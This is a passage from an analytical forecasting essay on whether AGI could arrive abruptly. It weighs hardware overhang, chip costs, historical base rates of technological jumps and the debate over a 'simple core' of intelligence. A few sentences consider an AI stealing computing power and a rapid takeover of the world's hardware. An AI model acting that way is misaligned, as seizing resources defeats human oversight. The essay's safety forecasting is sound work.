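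Astra shows how large that gap can be. If its training took 100 days, its chips averaged about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for 100,000 brain-equivalents by Carlsmith's central estimate. The self-improvement route would benefit from the same gap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses an example that starts with 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed.

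AI Impacts replied that new programs rarely cause a jump, even though almost all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good. The same holds for AI models, even though training one takes far more computing power than running it, because the previous model was also trained once and then run as many copies.

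Suppose N chips run software that does q units of useful work per chip. If better software raises q by 5%, total work rises by 5% whether N is a thousand or 40 million. Since the percentage gain doesn't depend on the number of chips, a jump can come only from software that is much better than what it replaces, or from chips that were doing something else before.

Epoch's figures put a rough limit on how much computing power could be moved to the best available model from other AI uses. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller language models, or systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Moving all of it to the best available model would slightly more than double the work such models do. The chip supply grows by more than that in a year.

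The reply therefore holds if Christiano is right that a slightly worse version of AGI comes first. It fails if a brain-like system overtakes language models late and quickly, as Byrnes expects, because every chip that switched to it would gain the full difference between the two. An overhang would make such a jump larger and more dangerous, but it isn't a reason to expect one, so the 40 million chips shouldn't persuade someone who doubts that an algorithm is missing.

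Progress in language models also shrinks the possible jump. In 2010, hardly any of the world's computers were doing the kind of intellectual work an AGI would do. Now a new algorithm would have to replace models that already do a growing share of AI research.

### Memory and the brain's efficiency

Counting FLOP probably overstates the number of copies, because an AGI also needs memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that when a model like Kimi generates text, chips spend more time fetching data than calculating. Companies keep costs down by letting many users share one set of weights. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 chips can serve about 870 people at once from a single 500-gigabyte copy of the weights.

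Copies of a brain-like system would find it harder to share weights if each copy kept updating its own as it learned. The same rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for only 26 separate copies. An AGI with one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s, so the world's 40 million chips could hold only about 32,000 of them.

Copies might avoid the memory problem by pooling what they learn, or by storing only their differences from a common original. They might also need to store far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. And the problem is easing. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. But a forecaster who expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning on the job should still expect fewer copies than the table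 shows.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who writes on LessWrong, raised a different objection in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He estimated that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit on energy efficiency, counting the energy needed to make operations reliable and to send signals along wires. The brain seems much more wasteful when compared only with the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information. Cannell also thinks the brain's learning method is reasonably efficient, though he regards that argument as less firm. If he is right on both counts, AGI can't run on vastly less computation than a brain uses, and better chip designs can't improve efficiency by many more orders of magnitude.

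Critics disputed the physics, particularly the energy needed to send a signal. But an overhang doesn't require chips to be more energy-efficient than the brain. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each, while a brain uses about 20 watts. At that rate, 40 million chips would draw as much power as two billion brains, but they would still do the work of 40 million. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each chip would cost 11 cents an hour.

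Cannell's argument is a stronger objection to the lowest estimates. It gives a reason to doubt that an AGI could run on 10¹³ FLOP per second, and so to doubt the table row that shows billions of copies. It also suggests that after the first AGI had filled the existing chips, it would have to wait for factories to make more.

### Chips already in use

The world's AI chips are already in use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and in November Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply. An AGI's developers would have to take hardware away from paying customers.

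Whether people running AGI copies could outbid other users for chips depends on what each copy would earn. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Spread over an average of about a million H100-equivalents, that comes to roughly $2 per chip-hour, or about $2.60 after the price rise. If each copy needed one chip, a human-level worker would cost less than $3 an hour, and whoever ran it could outbid almost any other user. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, each copy would need 100 chips and cost about $260 an hour, so it would be worth running only for well-paid expert work. The price of chips would also rise as people ran more copies.

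Access to hardware would depend heavily on who found the algorithm. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A large developer could run a new system on its own chips within days by suspending other work. At the central estimate of one H100 per brain-equivalent, the small team in Byrnes's scenario could use its ten H100s to run ten minds at human speed, or one at ten times human speed. Renting 100,000 chips for a month would cost the team nearly $190 million and would probably attract attention.

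Byrnes's team could still build a superintelligence on ten chips if he is right about how little computation it needs. If it needs much more, the team would depend on investors, a large company or an AI that could steal computing power. A takeover of the world's hardware within days is much more plausible if one of the big chip owners makes the discovery or copies it soon after publication.

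## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

Spare hardware would make a jump larger, but something else has to start it. Before looking for a cause in AI itself, a forecaster can check how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. That frequency gives a base rate, a starting probability that the forecaster can raise or lower for the ways AI differs from them.

### Counting years of progress

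AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

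The researchers usually assumed that the earlier trend was either a straight line or steady percentage growth. They called a jump moderate if it equaled ten to a hundred years of progress on that trend, and large if it equaled more. They also called it robust if the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends (the group's main page counts 38). Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

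- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Five more events caused moderate, robust jumps. Another 48 put some measure at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend, but that trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable.

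About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust jump, and the average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year. But the researchers chose these trends because they looked abrupt. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs, and calls the resulting set "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The 32% is therefore closer to an upper bound for ordinary technologies than to an estimate.

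### Fifty technologies from a list

To avoid this bias, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps (*Added techprior database*, 2020). Sempere read about each one and judged whether it had made a jump. Nineteen plausibly had, thirteen might have and eighteen probably hadn't. Twelve, or 24% of the 50, had jumps that looked big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA).

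This method can catch jumps that nobody has good numbers for, but it depends heavily on one person's judgement. Critics disputed several of the twelve cases. For example, the transistor design Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival.

Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. A third is a reasonable guess, because AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight technologies that both studies cover. Sempere also thought the test excluded some real jumps. Printing fails it, partly because book prices seem to have fallen about as sharply shortly before, when paper replaced parchment.

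To estimate timing, Sempere left out printing and measured how long the other eleven technologies took to make their first big jump, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies about a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump and, if there is one, a 2% chance per year of it happening, but admitted having no principled method for the change.

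If p is the chance that a technology is the jumping kind and r is its yearly chance of a jump, the chance of a jump within n years is p × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). Over 15 years this gives:

| Estimate | Chance it is the jumping kind | Yearly chance if so | Chance of a jump within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, any technology | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 14% = 1.4% |
| Sempere, adjusted for AI | 30% | 2% | 0.30 × 26% = 8% |

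AI Impacts' average of 0.1% a year would give 1.5%, close to the first row, but the agreement is partly luck. AI Impacts picked abrupt trends, which raised its average, but it also included thousands of years of slow or unrecorded progress, which lowered it.

If AI has made no large jump in the 70 years since the field was founded in 1956, it is less likely to be a technology prone to such jumps. A technology with a 1% chance of a jump each year has a 49% chance of going 70 years without one. Taking this into account lowers the probability that AI is prone to jumps from the general rate of 10% to about 5%, and the probability of a jump within 15 years to about 0.7%. Sempere's 30% already accounts for what was known about AI in 2020, so it doesn't need the same correction.

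Sempere noted that these probabilities might apply only while people do the research. People do a smaller share of the research in 2026 than they did in 2020.

### From a jump in AI to a sudden AGI

Even the 8% isn't the chance that AGI arrives suddenly. AI could make a huge jump in diagnosing cancer, for example, without getting any closer to AGI. A jump that produces AGI has to cover the whole remaining distance between the systems that precede it and AGI.

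Sempere's table came up again in the comments on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a post on LessWrong. One participant accepted a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but put the chance of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level well below 5%, before allowing for the chance of being wrong about the whole picture. The participant argued that people have worked hard on AI for decades, so they have probably found most of the easy improvements. The participant also argued that nobody could point to anything that would cause a jump, whereas nuclear weapons seem to have been foreseeable from physics. Byrnes would answer that the brain's learning algorithm is such a cause.

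The estimate should be higher for two other reasons. AI now improves so fast that a jump of five years' progress, too small for AI Impacts to count, might be enough to make earlier systems and the safety work done on them outdated. A yearly rate also gives the chance of a jump in any given year, when what matters is the chance that the progress that ends in AGI comes as a jump, whichever year that happens.

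Grace gives a figure that fits this question better: on average, large, robust jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in a trend. AI Impacts' trends were about three times as likely to contain such a jump as Sempere's technologies (32% against 10%). Dividing 14% by three to adjust for this gives between 4% and 5%.

This correction is crude, but the result is probably the most useful historical starting point. It may still be too high for AGI, because many of the jumps were in features that weren't the technology's main purpose, such as a ship's size, and general intelligence is a much broader measure. If weaker jumps are included, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7.

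### Nuclear weapons

Forecasters can also ask what caused past jumps and whether AI has a similar cause. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Between early gunpowder and 1942, the best explosive went from half as powerful as TNT to 1.85 times as powerful, a gain of about 0.11% a year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. At the earlier rate, going from 1.85 to 4,500 times would have taken about 6,800 years.

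In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) attributes the jump to new physics combined with a threshold. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. That alone needn't cause a jump, because the first version of an invention often achieves little of its potential. The first jet-powered cars to break the land speed record were only slightly faster than the cars they beat. But a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it.

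A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of about 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that Grace was probably talking about explosive power per unit of weight, and that on that measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including development, the bomb cost $111,000 per ton. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests a general reason. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but guns' value for money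 would hardly change.

Byrnes's scenario would be stranger than the atomic bomb in this respect. A small team with ten chips would gain an enormous advantage for very little money, even though companies already spend billions of dollars pursuing the same goal.

Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually have in mind a single pile of uranium, which goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds more material. That resembles an AI improving itself, but it has no bearing on how quickly explosives improved from one design to the next.

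### Planes and missiles

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. The fastest passenger liners had gone from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber at 106 knots. At the liners' rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken 361 years, but the flight came about ten years after the last record.

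Aeroplane speeds had made no such leap. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed for a liner in 1909. Grace notes that if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, so sixteen years of improvement in speed showed up in the Atlantic record all at once, when planes could finally fly that far.

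Intercontinental missiles jumped far ahead of the speed trend set by planes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic went from 288 knots in 1945 to about 10,000 in 1957, equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile could not have crossed the ocean only slightly faster than a plane, because it has no power for most of its flight and its range depends on its launch speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Covering 1,600 miles therefore takes a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots.

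Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of rockets separately from those of planes could have seen this jump coming. AI forecasters could similarly track unusual learning methods by their own measures, such as how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, even while language models beat them at everything useful. But forecasters in the 1950s knew how far a rocket had to fly to cross the Atlantic, whereas nobody knows what score on which measure would mean that a new learning method was about to produce AGI.

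Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes in this rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, researchers who have just seen a jump should expect the next big advance sooner than usual.

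### Measures that begin at zero

AI Impacts deliberately excluded jumps from zero, such as the first roller coaster, which took the number of roller coasters from zero to one. That is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate, but almost every invention produces such a jump on some measure, so counting them would be pointless.

According to the "starting high" argument, AGI could jump ahead of its trend because it would be the first of a very new kind of thing, so it might take some important measure straight from zero to a high value. Some measures do start high. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that width from much smaller planes.

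AI Impacts replies that the examples of starting high tend to be unimportant because, when people care about a result, they have usually been pursuing it by other means, and progress towards it is already under way. An AGI that transformed the economy would also cause a jump in something older, such as people's ability to turn resources into profit. The event would then count as an ordinary jump, and those are rare.

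The first transatlantic cable, laid in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its earlier trend. Transatlantic telegraph traffic started from zero, but people had been sending messages by ship for centuries, and those ships set the trend. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

The reply works if somebody has been tracking the older measure, and AI Impacts concedes that it may have overlooked some very broad measures. For AGI, an obvious candidate is the share of intellectual work that machines can do. Language models have already raised that share well above zero, so the starting-high argument is weaker now than when AI Impacts first considered it.

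### Whether anyone has time to react

The writer Gwern Branwen objected to this kind of analysis in a comment on Sempere's estimates. Gwern argued that with enough archives, variables and hindsight, someone can make almost any development look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years without knowing what it would lead to. Gwern thought it better to ask whether a change was abrupt for everyone else, and especially whether they could make decisions in time. For example, the Aztecs got no warning from the centuries of improvement in European ships.

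AI Impacts' own data on ships partly support the objection. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if earlier warships had been growing along a straight line or by a steady percentage. A curve that accelerates towards infinite size in the late 1860s fits the data better, and on that curve the ship was between 11 and 13 years ahead.

Sempere replied that this criticism did not apply, because the work on the sample of 50 did not involve searching for smooth curves. Radar improved in small steps over several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still counted it as a jump because progress was so fast. It also passed Gwern's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. If Sempere had explained away some real jumps, 24% would be a minimum.

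The reply defends the count, but Gwern is right that safety researchers mainly need to know how long people would have to respond. By that standard, even nuclear weapons arrived fairly slowly. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before their first use, even physicists didn't generally think they were possible. Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that they took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

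Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been enough for a decisive advantage. The United States had a lead of about four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. Commenters doubted that it could have used the lead to defeat the Soviet Union, because it had few bombs and the planes that carried them were slow. One added that factories took years to produce bombs in quantity, a delay that software doesn't have. An AGI could therefore give other countries less time to react than the atomic bomb did, even if it was a much smaller jump ahead of its trend. Neither AI Impacts nor Sempere recorded reaction times systematically, so their figures don't show how much warning to expect.

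## Whether intelligence has a simple core still to be found

Large jumps in technology are rare, so a forecaster who expects one to produce AGI should be able to name a cause. Byrnes names a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that brains have and language models lack. For such a core to make AGI arrive suddenly, a learning method much better than today's has to exist and be compact enough for a small group to finish. Incomplete versions also have to be nearly useless, because companies would otherwise exploit them early.

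The easiest of these claims to believe is that a better method exists. A 13-year-old has heard or read at most about 100 million words. Kimi K2, a large open language model, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. Children also learn from sight and touch, and evolution may have given them a head start, but a gap that large suggests that far more efficient learning is possible. It is harder to tell how simple the better method is and how abruptly it would become useful.

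### A short recipe for a brain

Byrnes's main argument is about the brain:

1. The human brain can learn to do science, found companies and build spacecraft.
2. People have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.
3. The brain's learning method must therefore have a fairly short description.
4. Scientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex and none that works as a useful program, so nobody has built this method yet.
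5. A compact and very capable learning method is therefore still waiting for someone to find it.

Some rough numbers support the step from genes to a short description. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 775 megabytes. Storing one byte for every synapse in the brain would take about 130,000 times as much. The genome is too small to contain a person's knowledge, or even a full wiring diagram, so it must contain rules for growing a brain that learns.

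But 775 megabytes is a high limit, given that programmers can write the code that trains a language model in a few thousand lines. A genome could hold thousands of separate tricks and still be tiny compared with the brain it builds, and fifteen people would not work out thousands of tricks in two years. A short description can also be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the one in the genome.

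Byrnes argues from the uniformity of the cortex that intelligence does not depend on thousands of separate tricks. If 100 million units all follow one procedure, researchers have less to discover. This helps his case, but the cortex does not work alone. It may do roughly what a language model does, building a model of the world by prediction, while older parts of the brain supply what language models lack. In that case, developers could add the missing parts to a language model one at a time and profit from each.

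The claim that nobody has built the method yet is also open to doubt, because if nobody knows how the cortex works, we can't be sure that it works differently from today's neural networks. AI Impacts mentions that current deep learning may already be the one algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment. In that case, there is no discovery left that could cause a jump. Researchers have built several quite different networks, such as Mamba and xLSTM, that roughly match transformers without clearly beating them. This may be because any sensible design gets about as much from the same data and computing power, or because all these designs lack the same ingredient.

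### From apes to people

People and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and their brains are still built on the same plan. Yet only people have science and industry. Some researchers conclude that a small change in design made people far more capable, and that a small change to an AI could do the same. Others emphasise size, because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size explains the difference in ability, AI systems should gain disproportionately from more hardware.

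AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success rather than for the things people are now good at. It is unclear that people were so far ahead of earlier hominids in that kind of success. Selection for science could probably have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that did science somewhat worse than people do. Christiano made much the same reply in *Takeoff speeds*. AI developers select for useful intellectual work, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

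The argument from size has a similar problem. If extra hardware is a cheap way to get large gains, developers will already be using a great deal of it when their systems approach human level. For a sudden jump, they would have to suddenly get much more hardware or find an algorithm that made good use of the hardware they already had.

Culture may also explain much of the gap. AI Impacts suggests that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to inventions such as language, which make groups intelligent. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering until farming began about 12,000 years ago. Farming, writing and science came after people had accumulated and shared enough knowledge.

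Byrnes instead concludes from the same history that the brain's learning method must be extremely general, because a brain that evolved on the African savannah later invented computers and rockets without any redesign. This is compatible with culture being important, but a brain-like AI wouldn't have to wait 300,000 years for a culture of its own, because it could read ours.

If shared knowledge was the main thing that separated people from apes, AI has already gone through that change. Language models have absorbed most of what people have written, and they became more capable over several years as they did so. The comparison with apes is therefore a weak reason to expect another jump.

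### AlphaGo Zero and the debate of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter most, and thought a project that had them could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought a mind gets most of its power from a huge stock of knowledge and special skills that nobody can acquire all at once. In his view, most innovations are small, and developers copy and trade them, so no project gets very far ahead. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984.

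In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The earlier version had learned from human games and used a more complicated design.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because a simple system had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within days, without using any of that knowledge or buying parts from other developers. Hanson replied that computer scientists had long been inventing simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that all of these together had not come close to human-level AI. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was anywhere near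 the last one needed.

Byrnes uses AlphaZero's progress at Go to argue that reaching human level is hard and that going beyond it then takes little extra work. But Go makes such progress unusually easy, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and the system can play millions of them. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a company or discovering a law of physics. Byrnes can answer that people learn to do both without a simulator, so some algorithm must be able to. That is true, but it repeats the argument from the brain, and AlphaZero adds little to it.

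The order of events at DeepMind also counts against a large jump. AlphaGo was already better than the human champion when AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and stronger system, replaced it. If general intelligence follows the same pattern, researchers will find the simple core after more complicated systems have taken over much of the world's intellectual work, so the jump will be smaller. AI Impacts adds that even if AlphaZero was a jump in playing many games with one program, it is unclear how hard anyone had tried before. A single case among so many advances in AI would also change the odds very little.

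Language models have since provided evidence for both sides of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky was right that one fairly simple design could handle translation, programming and mathematics, and nobody had to type in the knowledge as Cyc's staff did. But the models need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, and many companies build them by copying one another's methods.

### Simple ideas that people missed

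Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021. When many people badly want something, Christiano expects them to find the simple ways of getting it early, with first versions that work poorly. By his reasoning, if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible and simple, somebody should already have a crude version that makes money. Yudkowsky answered that people often overlook what later seems obvious, and that a technology can be nearly useless until it passes some threshold.

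Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on. In early 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the probability he committed to was only twice Christiano's. The models were also language models, which a large industry had been selling and improving for years, and Christiano expects powerful AI to develop that way.

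Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. His counterexamples are the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He adds that statisticians were confused about causation and correlation for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple, elegant framework.

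The bat and the suitcase show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a very long time. But few engineers were looking for either, and neither had much effect on the world. Bitcoin came after several weaker proposals for digital cash. The chain reaction is the best comparison, because physicists needed to understand the nucleus first, just as AI researchers may need to understand the brain. But within months of the discovery of fission in late 1938, physicists in several countries saw what it might mean, and their governments soon paid for research. Byrnes's scenario requires a discovery that is equally important and that almost nobody notices.

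AI Impacts says it would change its mind about the "one algorithm" argument if it had a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The small genome and uniform cortex are at least partial evidence that intelligence is that simple. Byrnes's examples are too few, and mostly too minor, to establish that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

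### Naming the bottleneck

Byrnes also challenges people who expect gradual progress to name what would slow it. Once a brain-like system is impressive and clearly on the way to AGI, some obstacle would have to keep it from becoming superintelligent through hundreds of person-years of further work, even though the same obstacle didn't stop it from becoming impressive. A critic can rule out size, speed or the number of copies as too easy to increase, but gradual progress still requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and Byrnes can't think of one.

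He adds that researchers who got stuck could turn to about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Those papers are little use to AI developers now, but he expects that once somebody understood in outline how the brain figures things out, developers could quickly pick out the tricks they needed.

A critic can answer that the obstacle is thousands of small problems, none of them slow to solve on its own. Byrnes considers this answer in a footnote and dismisses it by appealing to the simple core. His challenge therefore isn't separate evidence for the core, because it persuades only people who already believe in one.

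Experiments are another possible bottleneck, and they have delayed progress in language models before. From 2020, many developers followed a paper led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, which recommended making models very large and training them on comparatively little text. DeepMind corrected the balance in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

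A method that needs only ten chips would avoid this delay, since a team could repeat its experiments every few weeks. But it could still face a longer delay, because a system that learns by acting can't learn about customers or chemical reactions faster than they respond. Byrnes expects such a system to get much further than a person would with the same experience, by thinking harder about it. That may be right for mathematics and programming, but it is less clear for biology or business.

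### Where algorithmic gains have come from

The history of language models is evidence about whether intelligence has a simple core still to be found. If progress in algorithms comes from a few big ideas, another one could plausibly be missing, but if it comes from a long series of small improvements, a new method would probably need its own long series.

Older evidence suggests that algorithms improve in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grace's 2013 study of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and the algorithmic improvements tended to be incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace considered the estimates optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the fields improving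 fastest.

By one widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made less than a tenfold difference, and they estimate that changes they didn't test added less than another factor of ten.

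That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The advantage of the transformer grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the advantage was 77-fold at the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017, when the transformer was invented, and it kept growing as they bought more chips. At the scale of 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

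| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes counted | about 2.6-fold |
| Together | 3,360-fold |

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total, measured in powers of ten. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers and leading models have hundreds of billions or more. But if the result is even roughly right, the transformer, introduced in 2017, has mattered more than all the later tweaks to the design.

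This supports Byrnes's view by showing that a single idea can be worth hundreds of ordinary improvements, but the way the gain arrived does not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls an algorithm "scale-dependent" if it offers little or no benefit in small training runs and more in larger ones. The transformer fits this description, so its full effect appeared only after years of spending on chips. Byrnes needs an algorithm that works extremely well on ten chips. By the figures given earlier, he expects it to reach AGI with about 47,000 times less computation than OpenAI used to train Astra, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found less than a hundredfold gain in eleven years for small training runs.

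Byrnes can reply that trends in one kind of AI have no bearing on a different kind. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future. But if the missing algorithm's benefits depend on scale, as the transformer's do, those with the most chips will benefit first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that case, a brilliant discovery would do little for a small team, but a company with a large cluster might still see a sudden gain.

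Byrnes reads the same results differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He describes one school of thought, which he loosely associates with Christiano, in which people working on one kind of machine learning soon come close to the best that their data and hardware allow. In the other, there are always thousands of person-years of improvements left to make, and they add up to enormous gains. Christiano wrote in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art within three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice the upper end of Byrnes's own range for getting from an impressive system to superintelligence.

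Byrnes uses a view of Christiano's to argue for a sudden takeoff. If researchers quickly approach the limits of a method, and the hardware for a new method already exists, they should reach superintelligence soon after finding that method. Christiano expects hardware and data, which grow gradually, to determine the speed of progress. On this reading, the two disagree mainly about whether there is a very different method that needs much less compute.

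Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, have probably increased training efficiency less than tenfold. As a check, he compares OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a small model that matches it and costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less. He guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, better use of the chips by 2.5 and better training text by 8, which multiply to 600.

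One commenter on the post objected that the 2025 experiments had tested only six innovations, while recent Chinese models used fifteen others, including a training procedure that alone doubles efficiency. A member of the research team replied that the study covered nothing after mid-2023. Other commenters doubted that experiments on tiny models could reveal what matters in large ones. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and doesn't regard the comparison as strong evidence.

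Later work gives some support to his guess about training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. They warn that good text probably matters more for small models, and that better designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because the term usually includes gains from better data.

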